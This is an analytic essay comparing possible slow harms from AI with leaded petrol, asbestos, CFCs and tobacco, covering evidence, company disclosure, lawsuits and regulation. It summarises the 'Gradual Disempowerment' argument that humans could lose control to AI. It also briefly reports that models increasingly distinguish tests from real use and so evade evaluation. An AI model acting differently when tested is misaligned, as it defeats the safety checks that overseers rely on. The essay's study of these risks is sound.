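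METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably put some people off.

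In the new results, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones. For each group, the plausible range ran from a substantial time saving to tasks taking 9 per cent longer. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

For example, a hypothetical programmer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 60 per cent on the other 30, an average of 25 per cent. If the programmer holds those 30 back from the experiment because doing them without AI would be miserable, the measured saving will be 10 per cent. As the tools improve, people hold back more tasks, so the experiment becomes less informative.

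METR's potential controls knew about AI and preferred to keep using it. Studies of AI can also have the same problem as Robert Kehoe's lead studies, in which the controls had absorbed lead without knowing it. By 2025 nearly half of American workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, pictures or code. If 90 per cent of a group of users rely on it, and so do 50 per cent of the supposed non-users, a comparison will show only 40 per cent of the effect. Some controls also hide their use. In 2023, researchers estimated that at least a third of the people they had paid online to summarise texts had used a language model to do it.

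METR suggests paying more for short, intensive experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The third option would stop programmers from choosing tasks that suit them, but more of them would refuse to take part because they might have to give up AI completely. METR also plans to use existing records of how people work.

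Records made before 2022 could serve as a baseline for AI, as early ozone readings at Halley station did for CFCs, but they exist only for things that someone happened to be measuring. It is hard to get people to go without AI in studies of whether it speeds up their work. A speed-up is a benefit, but the same difficulty will affect any study of harm that needs people to go without AI for months.

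### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In March 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that used text or one of two kinds of voice, and conversations that were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

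Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this part of the trial was not an experiment. Lonely people quite likely do turn to chatbots, which makes reverse causation more plausible here than in Ronald Fisher's far-fetched idea that early cancer might make people smoke. The analysis adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but someone whose life got worse during the month might have become both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the average participant used it for only about five minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

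In a trial published in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues assigned 3,532 people to chatbots that differed in how strongly they were designed to build a relationship with the user. Over a month, people became attached to the chatbots without any clear benefit to their emotional health. An experiment can therefore show that a chatbot's design affects attachment. But a month is too short to show whether attachment later damages friendships or marriages, and it would be unethical to run a trial that tried to make people dependent for ten years.

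AI developers have published some figures on emotional use of their chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over 1.2 million people. Anthropic had reported in June that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude were about emotional matters, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent. The figures are not comparable, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted conversations, and each company used its own definitions and software to find the cases. Outsiders cannot check either figure, because the companies hold the messages.

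Both figures also lack a baseline, because nobody could be attached to ChatGPT before it existed. Some people who are now attached to it might otherwise have been absorbed in television or games, or have had no company at all. It would be more useful to know whether they are worse off, which the companies' counts don't show.

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative's suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son. The case ended in a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT.

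Lawsuits over harm from chatbots include a complete, dated record of exposure, which asbestos lawyers never had. They can also force companies to hand over internal documents, as the tobacco lawsuits did. But a court cannot see what the same person would have done without the chatbot. The cases that reach court are not typical either, because lawyers choose the ones with the most shocking messages.

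Courts are even less able to show how common the harm is. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, some 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by a fifth, there would be about 14,000 more deaths, but a few dozen lawsuits would not show whether this had happened. Lawsuits also leave out anyone a chatbot may have talked out of suicide.

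Even good statistics might not help a particular family. In lawsuits over toxic substances, a court usually asks whether the product more likely than not caused the illness. If a product multiplies a risk by R, the chance that it caused a given case is roughly

(R − 1) / R

If a product raises the risk of a fatal disease by one-fifth, the chance that it caused any particular death from that disease is one in six. The chance exceeds one half only if the product more than doubles the risk. If it doesn't, every family might lose in court even if the product had killed thousands. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the regulation of toxic substances, predicts that most victims of slow AI harms will be impossible to identify individually. It suggests learning from laws that presume causation or shift the burden of proof.

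### Gradual loss of human influence

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four other researchers published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper arguing that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and protest, and partly because nothing works without them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
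2. AI becomes able to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply. Firms and governments that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them. Formal controls such as elections also weaken, because they partly depended on people being needed.
4. These losses feed one another. Firms that run on AI can spend their profits on influencing laws, for example, while news and entertainment made by AI change what voters think is normal.
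5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

AI developers' safety tests would probably not detect gradual loss of control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that developers typically test for help with weapons, for hacking and for sudden loss of control, and treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk. Each test examines one AI system at a time, but in Kulveit and Douglas's account, gradual loss of control could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

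One objection is that people would still own the machines, and shareholders can receive a factory's profits and replace its managers without working there. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that ownership depends on courts and police, and so on a state that still acts on what owners want. This answer is stronger for small shareholders than for the few people who might own most of the AI. With those few owners, the danger looks more like a traditional concentration of power.

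Another objection is that if everyone had a loyal and capable AI adviser, the advisers would notice the danger and help people act together. That could happen, but people who see a danger clearly still don't always cooperate. For example, each country in an arms race may understand that all would be better off stopping, and yet continue.

The historical evidence is mixed on the third step, which most of the argument depends on. Some political scientists find that governments that rely on oil money, and so need little from taxpayers, tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Earlier machines displaced huge numbers of farm workers without making people powerless, but those workers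 found other jobs that employers needed them to do. The argument assumes that AI would leave very few such jobs.

Like the 1974 warning about CFCs, this prediction is based on a mechanism and was made before anyone had measured the harm. The early steps in Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's argument had much stronger evidence, because scientists had already measured the gas in the air and the speed of the reactions. For AI, even the second step has mostly not happened, since employment in the most exposed American occupations is still growing. No one has measured how quickly a government loses interest in citizens it doesn't need, and the speed probably varies by country.

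A conclusion that depends on a long chain of uncertain steps can also be doubtful even when each step is fairly likely. For illustration, if four steps each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the last would happen about 41 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, it would happen about 6 per cent of the time. However, the reactions missing from the CFC forecasts made the damage worse. Social forecasts leave out far more, and the omissions could make the harm larger or smaller than forecast.

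Unlike chlorine in the ozone layer, voters and lawmakers can change their behaviour in response to a forecast. If they respond in time to prevent the harm, the warning will look mistaken. If they do not, it may be hard to prove that AI caused the harm.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as the share of national income that goes to AI rather than human workers, how much AI contributes to writing laws and making large business decisions, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Economists already calculate the share of income that goes to workers. In the United States it has drifted down since about 2000, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker trade unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms, among other things, so a further fall would not show that AI was responsible. Nobody regularly measures the share of laws or business decisions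 that AI shapes. Governments could start measuring these shares now, while they are still small enough to serve as a baseline.

The table applies the five questions to the four suspected harms.

| | Jobs for young workers | Loss of skill | Emotional dependence | Loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is exposure recorded? | Partly. Researchers mostly infer it from occupation. | Sometimes. Hospitals can record which examinations used AI. | Yes, message by message, but the companies hold the records. | Hardly at all. |
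| Is there an unexposed baseline? | Yes, in payrolls from before 2022 and less exposed occupations. | A shrinking one. Many people no longer want to work without AI. | A poor one. People who avoid chatbots differ from those who use them. | Almost none. Few countries will go without AI, and older trends were already moving. |
| Latency | Months for hiring, decades for a shortage of experienced workers. | Possibly months, but nobody has followed people for years. | Weeks for attachment, unknown for lasting harm. | Probably decades. |
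| Confounders | Remote work, education and the end of the pandemic boom. | Heavier workloads and different patients. | Loneliness and illness that came first. | Foreign trade, large firms and ordinary politics. |
| Mechanism | Plausible, with some support from which tasks people hand over. | Plausible, and trials support it for learning. | Partly shown by trials that varied the chatbot's design. | A chain of argument whose main steps nobody has measured. |

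## What AI developers disclose and dispute

Researchers who study the slow effects of AI depend partly on AI developers for records, and sometimes for money. Leaded-petrol and cigarette companies had similar control over evidence, and some critics say AI companies are repeating what the tobacco companies did. Parts of that comparison are accurate, but AI developers differ in publicly warning that their own product could do great harm.

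### The tobacco comparison

In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies knowingly mislead the public, as tobacco companies did, and that they fund researchers whose conflicts of interest often go unmentioned. Her evidence is mostly about tobacco and oil, and she asks why AI companies should be any different. That is a good reason to check whether AI companies behave the same way, but it doesn't show that they do.

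Solid evidence shows that technology companies fund outside researchers. In a 2021 paper that Guest cites, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at four leading universities. More than half of those who disclosed their funding had taken money from large technology companies. In March 2025 OpenAI promised 50 million dollars in grants, computing and access to its models to a group of 15 research institutions. Later that year it offered up to 2 million dollars for research on AI and mental health, while families were suing it over suicides.

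AI companies do not dominate research on AI's harms the way Robert Kehoe dominated research on leaded petrol. Economists studied young workers' jobs using payroll data and online CVs that no AI developer controlled. OpenAI worked on the chatbot trial in which heavier users ended up lonelier, Anthropic worked on the one in which programmers learned less, and both companies allowed the results to be published. However, readers can't tell from published studies what companies chose not to publish.

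Critics have a stronger case on control of data. Academics compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though this overstates the change because the researchers had changed some questions and added more secretive companies. But they found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and what effects this has, which is information that anyone studying slow harm needs.

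In December 2025 *Wired* reported that former OpenAI employees thought the company had become reluctant to publish research on economic harm from AI. One economist left after telling colleagues that his team was drifting into advocacy. OpenAI disputed this and said it had broadened the team's work. The allegation concerns priorities, and no suppressed result comparable to the mouse tumours at the Saranac Laboratory has come to light.

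Lobbying is the best documented way AI developers have opposed regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from the growing number of state laws. The House of Representatives then passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. In August investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

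The AI industry is divided, whereas most of the big American cigarette makers agreed on a joint campaign in 1953. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a ban on state AI laws. In 2026 his company gave 20 million dollars to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

Calls for more evidence fit AI least well. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril points out that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence against social media was too weak. He thinks AI companies talk about future dangers instead. When sued, however, they do dispute causation. OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide began "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders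 to suicides*.

Doubt about causes is sometimes justified, as it is about AI's effect on young workers' jobs. In *AI And The Merchants of Doubt*, the blogger onepercentrule suggests that honest doubters, unlike the tobacco companies, say what evidence would be enough, who should test for it and who is responsible if the product fails. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed harm, but this only half passes the test because the company reserved the right to decide what counted as reputable.

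### Companies that warn about their own product

Developers usually release a new model with a "system card" or "model card" that describes the model's tests and risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks. In the 1950s, cigarette companies published nothing like this about their own research.

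Model cards and system cards were voluntary, and companies sometimes published them late or not at all. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it released a model card. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

Some warnings are much stronger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the speed of work on the most advanced systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

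Kayser-Bril argues that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies by making existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and by suggesting that only the makers can handle so powerful a technology. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 but that none of them paused. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that same year. Kayser-Bril also notes that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, and says that she pushed to weaken the EU's planned AI law a few months later.

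Dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking governments to pay for defences against AI cyberattacks. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied that the companies had helped to create the danger and had fought regulation for years. He said that if the threat justifies urgent public action, it also justifies binding rules on the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Neither Branch nor Kayser-Bril was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", which came out three months after Kayser-Bril's article.

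Any company that warns of disaster while lobbying against rules will find Branch's argument hard to answer. The argument is weaker against Anthropic, which endorsed California's 2025 AI safety law, than against OpenAI, whose president helped fund a campaign against the legislator who wrote a similar law.

Kayser-Bril's claim that the warnings distract from present harm is easier to test. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Legislators have less time than survey participants, so they might still neglect one subject for another. But the history of the EU law does not fit his claim well. Much of the pressure to weaken it in late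 2023 came from France and Germany, which were worried about their own young AI companies. The final law also gave makers of general-purpose models duties that the 2021 draft did not contain.

A company's warning about AI can be sincere and still attract investors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research made modern AI possible, give similar warnings, and neither runs an AI company. Employees who sign a statement about slowing AI development may own shares that would lose value if development slowed. A warning also creates legal risk for a company, because it shows that the company knew of a danger. The better test of sincerity is whether a company gives something up to act on its warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training later in 2026, but only after their systems had caused serious incidents.

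### Sudden and gradual harm

Developers' safety tests mostly cover sudden harm, and the companies say much less about harm that builds up over years of ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks before releasing a model, and said it would handle it through its usage rules instead. Six months later it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

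For gradual harms, AI companies may therefore resemble the lead companies more than the tobacco companies. Nobody has shown that AI companies know of widespread, lasting harm and deny it. But they have published no study that follows consenting users for years alongside a comparison group, though they could run one. General Motors was in much the same position when it began selling leaded petrol.

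### What the law requires

Bommasani and colleagues drew two main lessons from tobacco. Companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, because tobacco companies had evidence that consumers and regulators lacked. Independent parties should also check companies' claims, because tobacco companies managed to confuse the public even about published findings. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after a product's release. They caution that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco companies.

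They also blame weak federal rules for blocking stronger action by the states. The 1966 federal cigarette warning said only that smoking "may be hazardous", while a South Dakota bill had proposed a skull and crossbones. Opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws can reasonably cite this example.

California passed its law in September 2025, three months after the report. New York followed in December with a law largely modelled on it. The EU's duties come from its 2024 AI Act and a voluntary code that explains how to comply.

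| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Disclosure | Large developers publish a safety plan, and a report with each new model | Similar | Mostly to the regulator, plus a public summary of training data |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the regulator |
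| Outside checks | Developers must say how far outsiders took part in testing | No annual audit | The code expects outside evaluators for most of the riskiest models |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the most serious risks | No special protection | The general whistleblower law covers the AI Act from August 2026 |

When the California report came out, New York and Illinois were considering bills that would have required annual outside audits. New York dropped the audits before its bill passed. Without audits, an official can check whether a company published its safety plan, but can't easily check whether the plan is true. That leaves developers with some of the power that General Motors had over the Bureau of Mines tests.

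California's law would also miss most of the harms caused by the four older products. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage. No single incident caused the lung cancers or the lost IQ points. Even the poisonings at the Bayway plant, which killed five men and made 35 ill, would not have met this threshold. The law's special protection for whistleblowers uses the same definition, so it may not cover an employee who finds that a chatbot is gradually worsening users' loneliness.

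The EU defines systemic risk broadly, to include harm to public health and to society as a whole, but its code of practice concentrates on four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation is likely to cause harm gradually.

A second Californian law comes closer to requiring the records a historian of asbestos might ask for. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and from July 2027 they must tell the state each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service. These counts will give outsiders figures that each company now keeps to itself, though they will not show whether chatbots cause suicides.

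### The social-media trials

Lawsuits helped open the tobacco companies' files and are now helping to open those of social-media companies. Some of these companies also make AI chatbots and face similar claims that they designed a product to be hard to stop using.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that using YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury, which was not unanimous, found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

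In a civil trial over social media addiction, the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. According to one, the company had to attract teens before they turned 13 to "win big with teens". According to another, an 11-year-old was four times as likely to return to Instagram as to a rival app, although Instagram requires users to be 13. *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports both documents, but its headline wrongly uses "guilty" for a civil case.

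The documents are good evidence of what Meta wanted but weak evidence of how much harm it did. The jury's finding on harm was also narrow. Meta argued that Kaley's home life was to blame, but Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. By that test, a smoker who worked with asbestos and got lung cancer could probably blame either product. The verdict therefore does not show what share of teenage depression comes from social media.

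Court papers that became public in November 2025 contain more direct evidence about cause. They describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. The school districts suing Meta allege that it buried the result. Meta says it ended the work because the method was flawed. The flaw may be real, since the participants knew they had given up Facebook and this might have affected their answers. But outside scientists could have judged that if Meta had published the study.

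In August four states took Meta to trial in Oakland on behalf of a larger group. Arturo Béjar, a former employee, testified that internal studies had found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company publicly admitted. The two sides settled midway through the second week of a trial that was due to last until early October. Meta agreed to pay up to 17 billion dollars over ten years, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). That is roughly the company's profit for a single quarter. Meta also agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent allows more, and to take on an independent auditor with wide access to its information.

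Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing in its teen social media settlement (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Many commentators called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. The tobacco companies had to pay the states an estimated 200 to 240 billion dollars over 25 years, or 8 to 10 billion a year. Meta will pay less than 2 billion a year, though it is only one company.

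A settlement also stops the evidence from coming out. The next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles after Kaley either settled or dropped their claims. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled another case in October, just after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant in that case, settled on 2 November. Kaley's was still the only individual claim of this kind in Los Angeles to have reached a verdict. The 1998 tobacco settlement was more useful to historians because it required the companies to release their papers.

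### The chatbot cases

Social-media companies often rely on Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, which protects them from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker cannot easily use this defence, because its own system writes the answers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots, and that more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI by June. Florida had just become the first state to sue the company. Eight more states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that many of the claims resemble those against Meta. The eight states used the same lawyers and much of the same wording, so their suits count as one argument rather than eight independent ones.

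So far these are allegations. One man says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. In November, a San Francisco court was still hearing arguments over whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible for suicides that families blame on ChatGPT.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medicine, and that this led to her death in February 2026. They cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice is weaker. Her parents argue that OpenAI could have made the medical rule just as firm. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model that it has since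 withdrawn, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

Bommasani and colleagues expect openness to protect careful companies from lawsuits, because these companies can point to good practices that outsiders have verified. The Wan case suggests that openness can also give lawyers an argument they would not have had against a more secretive company. If companies conclude that publishing their rules and test results mainly helps people sue them, they will publish less wherever the law allows. A legal duty to disclose removes that choice and exposes secretive companies to the same risk as open ones.

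## Whether gradual change leaves time to correct mistakes with AI

Secretive companies would matter less if AI changed society slowly enough for people to find mistakes and fix them. That hope rests on five claims:

1. People will survive the early mistakes.
2. They will notice the harm.
3. They will trace it to AI.
4. Someone will be able and willing to act.
5. People can then undo the damage.

If any of these is false, harm may simply build up gradually. Leaded fuel took 14 years to make up 70 per cent of American petrol, and asbestos, CFCs and cigarettes also spread over decades. Governments had plenty of time to correct mistakes but mostly didn't use it.

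### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that there will be enough time to correct mistakes with AI. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations and laws then adapt. AI does good or harm only once people use it, so the later stages limit how fast its effects arrive, however quickly laboratories work. Each stage also gives managers, regulators and users a chance to step in.

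Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. AI has met similar obstacles. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since.

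Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with important work only after it has done less important work well. They expect careless companies to lose business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo leads, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and these would help whatever AI turns out to do. They reject calculations that multiply the harm of a possible disaster by its probability, because there are no past AI disasters to estimate the probability from. But officials who decide to wait are also guessing that the probability is low.

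Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not mean that AI is harmless when they call it a "normal" technology. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that companion chatbots and the effects of chatbot flattery surprised most observers. They add that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more reassuring about sudden catastrophe than about slow harm, because the four older products were normal technologies too. The obstacles they describe also slow down organisations more than individuals. A hospital has to buy, test and approve a new system, but a lonely teenager can start talking to a chatbot immediately and could become emotionally dependent on it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*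 (2026). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point about criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI.

According to *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean AI resembles older technologies.

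### Surviving early mistakes

Millions of people died from the early mistakes with leaded fuel, asbestos, CFCs and tobacco, but governments and scientists could still act. They could probably still act if AI led to lost jobs and skills. A gradual loss of human influence would be different, because it would weaken the voters and officials who would have to correct it.

People who survive a mistake can also wrongly conclude that they were safe. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth flight in 1986. The successful flights had made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Supporters of leaded petrol were similarly reassured in 1925 by 27 months of sales without a known injury to the public.

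### How much harm could already be hidden

Slow harm is harder to see when use grows quickly. If use doubles every D years and harm takes L years to appear, the share of the eventual harm that is already visible is 2^(−L/D), as derived earlier for asbestos. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, so use doubled about every eight months. Growth that fast seldom lasts, so the table uses a doubling time of ten months and compares it with ten years, roughly the doubling time of asbestos use.

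| Time before harm appears | Visible share if use doubles every 10 months | Visible share if use doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 81% | 98% |
| 1 year | 44% | 93% |
| 3 years | 8% | 81% |
| 10 years | almost none | 50% |

If a chatbot caused some lasting harm three years after use, doctors and researchers could so far have seen only about a twelfth of the harm that past use would eventually cause. With asbestos, a 36-year delay would have left the same share unseen.

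The example assumes that such a harm exists, which nobody has shown, and that every user-week causes the same amount of it. It also assumes steady growth with no starting date, although ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Leaving out the use assumed before that date cuts the visible share to about 4 per cent, but companies may have made later versions safer, which would raise the share.

The number of users cannot keep growing at this rate for long. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives an estimate that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI, which leaves about 1.5 billion who do. The number of users can double only two or three more times before it includes everyone. People may still spend more hours with AI each year, but the visible share would start to rise.

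Harms that appear within weeks are much easier to notice. The formula is worrying for loss of skill, or for damage to friendships and careers, because nobody yet knows how long these harms take to appear.

### Tracing harm to a product

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people cannot always trace harm to a product. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. They call attributing harm to social media "extremely hard", because the research is still disputed, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

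Most of the slow harms that people suspect AI of causing are like those attributed to social media, in that something else could be the cause. Remote work, for example, could explain much of the gap in young workers' jobs. The penalties that self-driving companies faced depended on everyone knowing whose car had crashed, so those cases are a poor guide to whether markets and regulators will correct these harms.

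### The evidence dilemma

Even people who are able to act must decide how much evidence to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. Officials who act early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait for firm evidence may leave the public unprotected.

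Collingridge's dilemma is similar, but he was mainly concerned that control becomes more expensive with time. With AI, the evidence can also go out of date. In the year before the report, AI went from reliably completing coding tasks that would take a programmer under ten minutes to completing ones that would take about half an hour. A study that followed users for five years would mostly describe systems no longer in use. Asbestos researchers had the same problem when factories changed their dust levels faster than the disease developed.

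Testing systems before release partly solves this problem, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become less reliable. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not say which mistake is worse.

When harms appear slowly, officials will probably act too late more often than too early. A company hurt by a bad rule can complain within months, but people harmed by the lack of a rule may not know it for decades.

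Casper and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that some rules avoid the dilemma. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because they produce evidence.

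They propose fifteen such measures, including model registration and independent risk assessments. The one most likely to reveal a slow harm would require developers to report regularly on how people use a system after release and what effects it has. Of the seven jurisdictions they checked in February 2025, only the European Union required such reports.

They also argue that demands for strong evidence have often delayed action. They print unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which come from debates about tobacco or fossil fuels and which from debates about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula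 for inaction and delay".

By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had reviewed more than thirty studies of smoking and lung cancer, but in 2024 nobody had evidence that AI had caused mass casualties. So the similar wording doesn't mean that both speakers were wrong. People who asked for more evidence about mobile phones and brain tumours seem to have been right.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed company ties. The article was later updated with a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. But its high standard of evidence applied only to "highly committal" policies, which would leave room for most of the fifteen measures.

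Casper and colleagues reply to the objection that their measures would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding ones. Others fear that the resulting information would lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that evidence is supposed to inform lawmakers, and that the information would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded them.

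Leaded petrol suggests a harder objection, which is that plans to gather evidence can replace action. In 1926 an official committee asked for further study, but the fuel went back on sale and the study never took place. To prevent this, officials would need to decide beforehand which findings would trigger a restriction and who will pay for the later years of the study.

### Who would act

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, meaning measures that restrict people because of harm that has not yet happened, burden companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. For example, the US government tried in the 1990s to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

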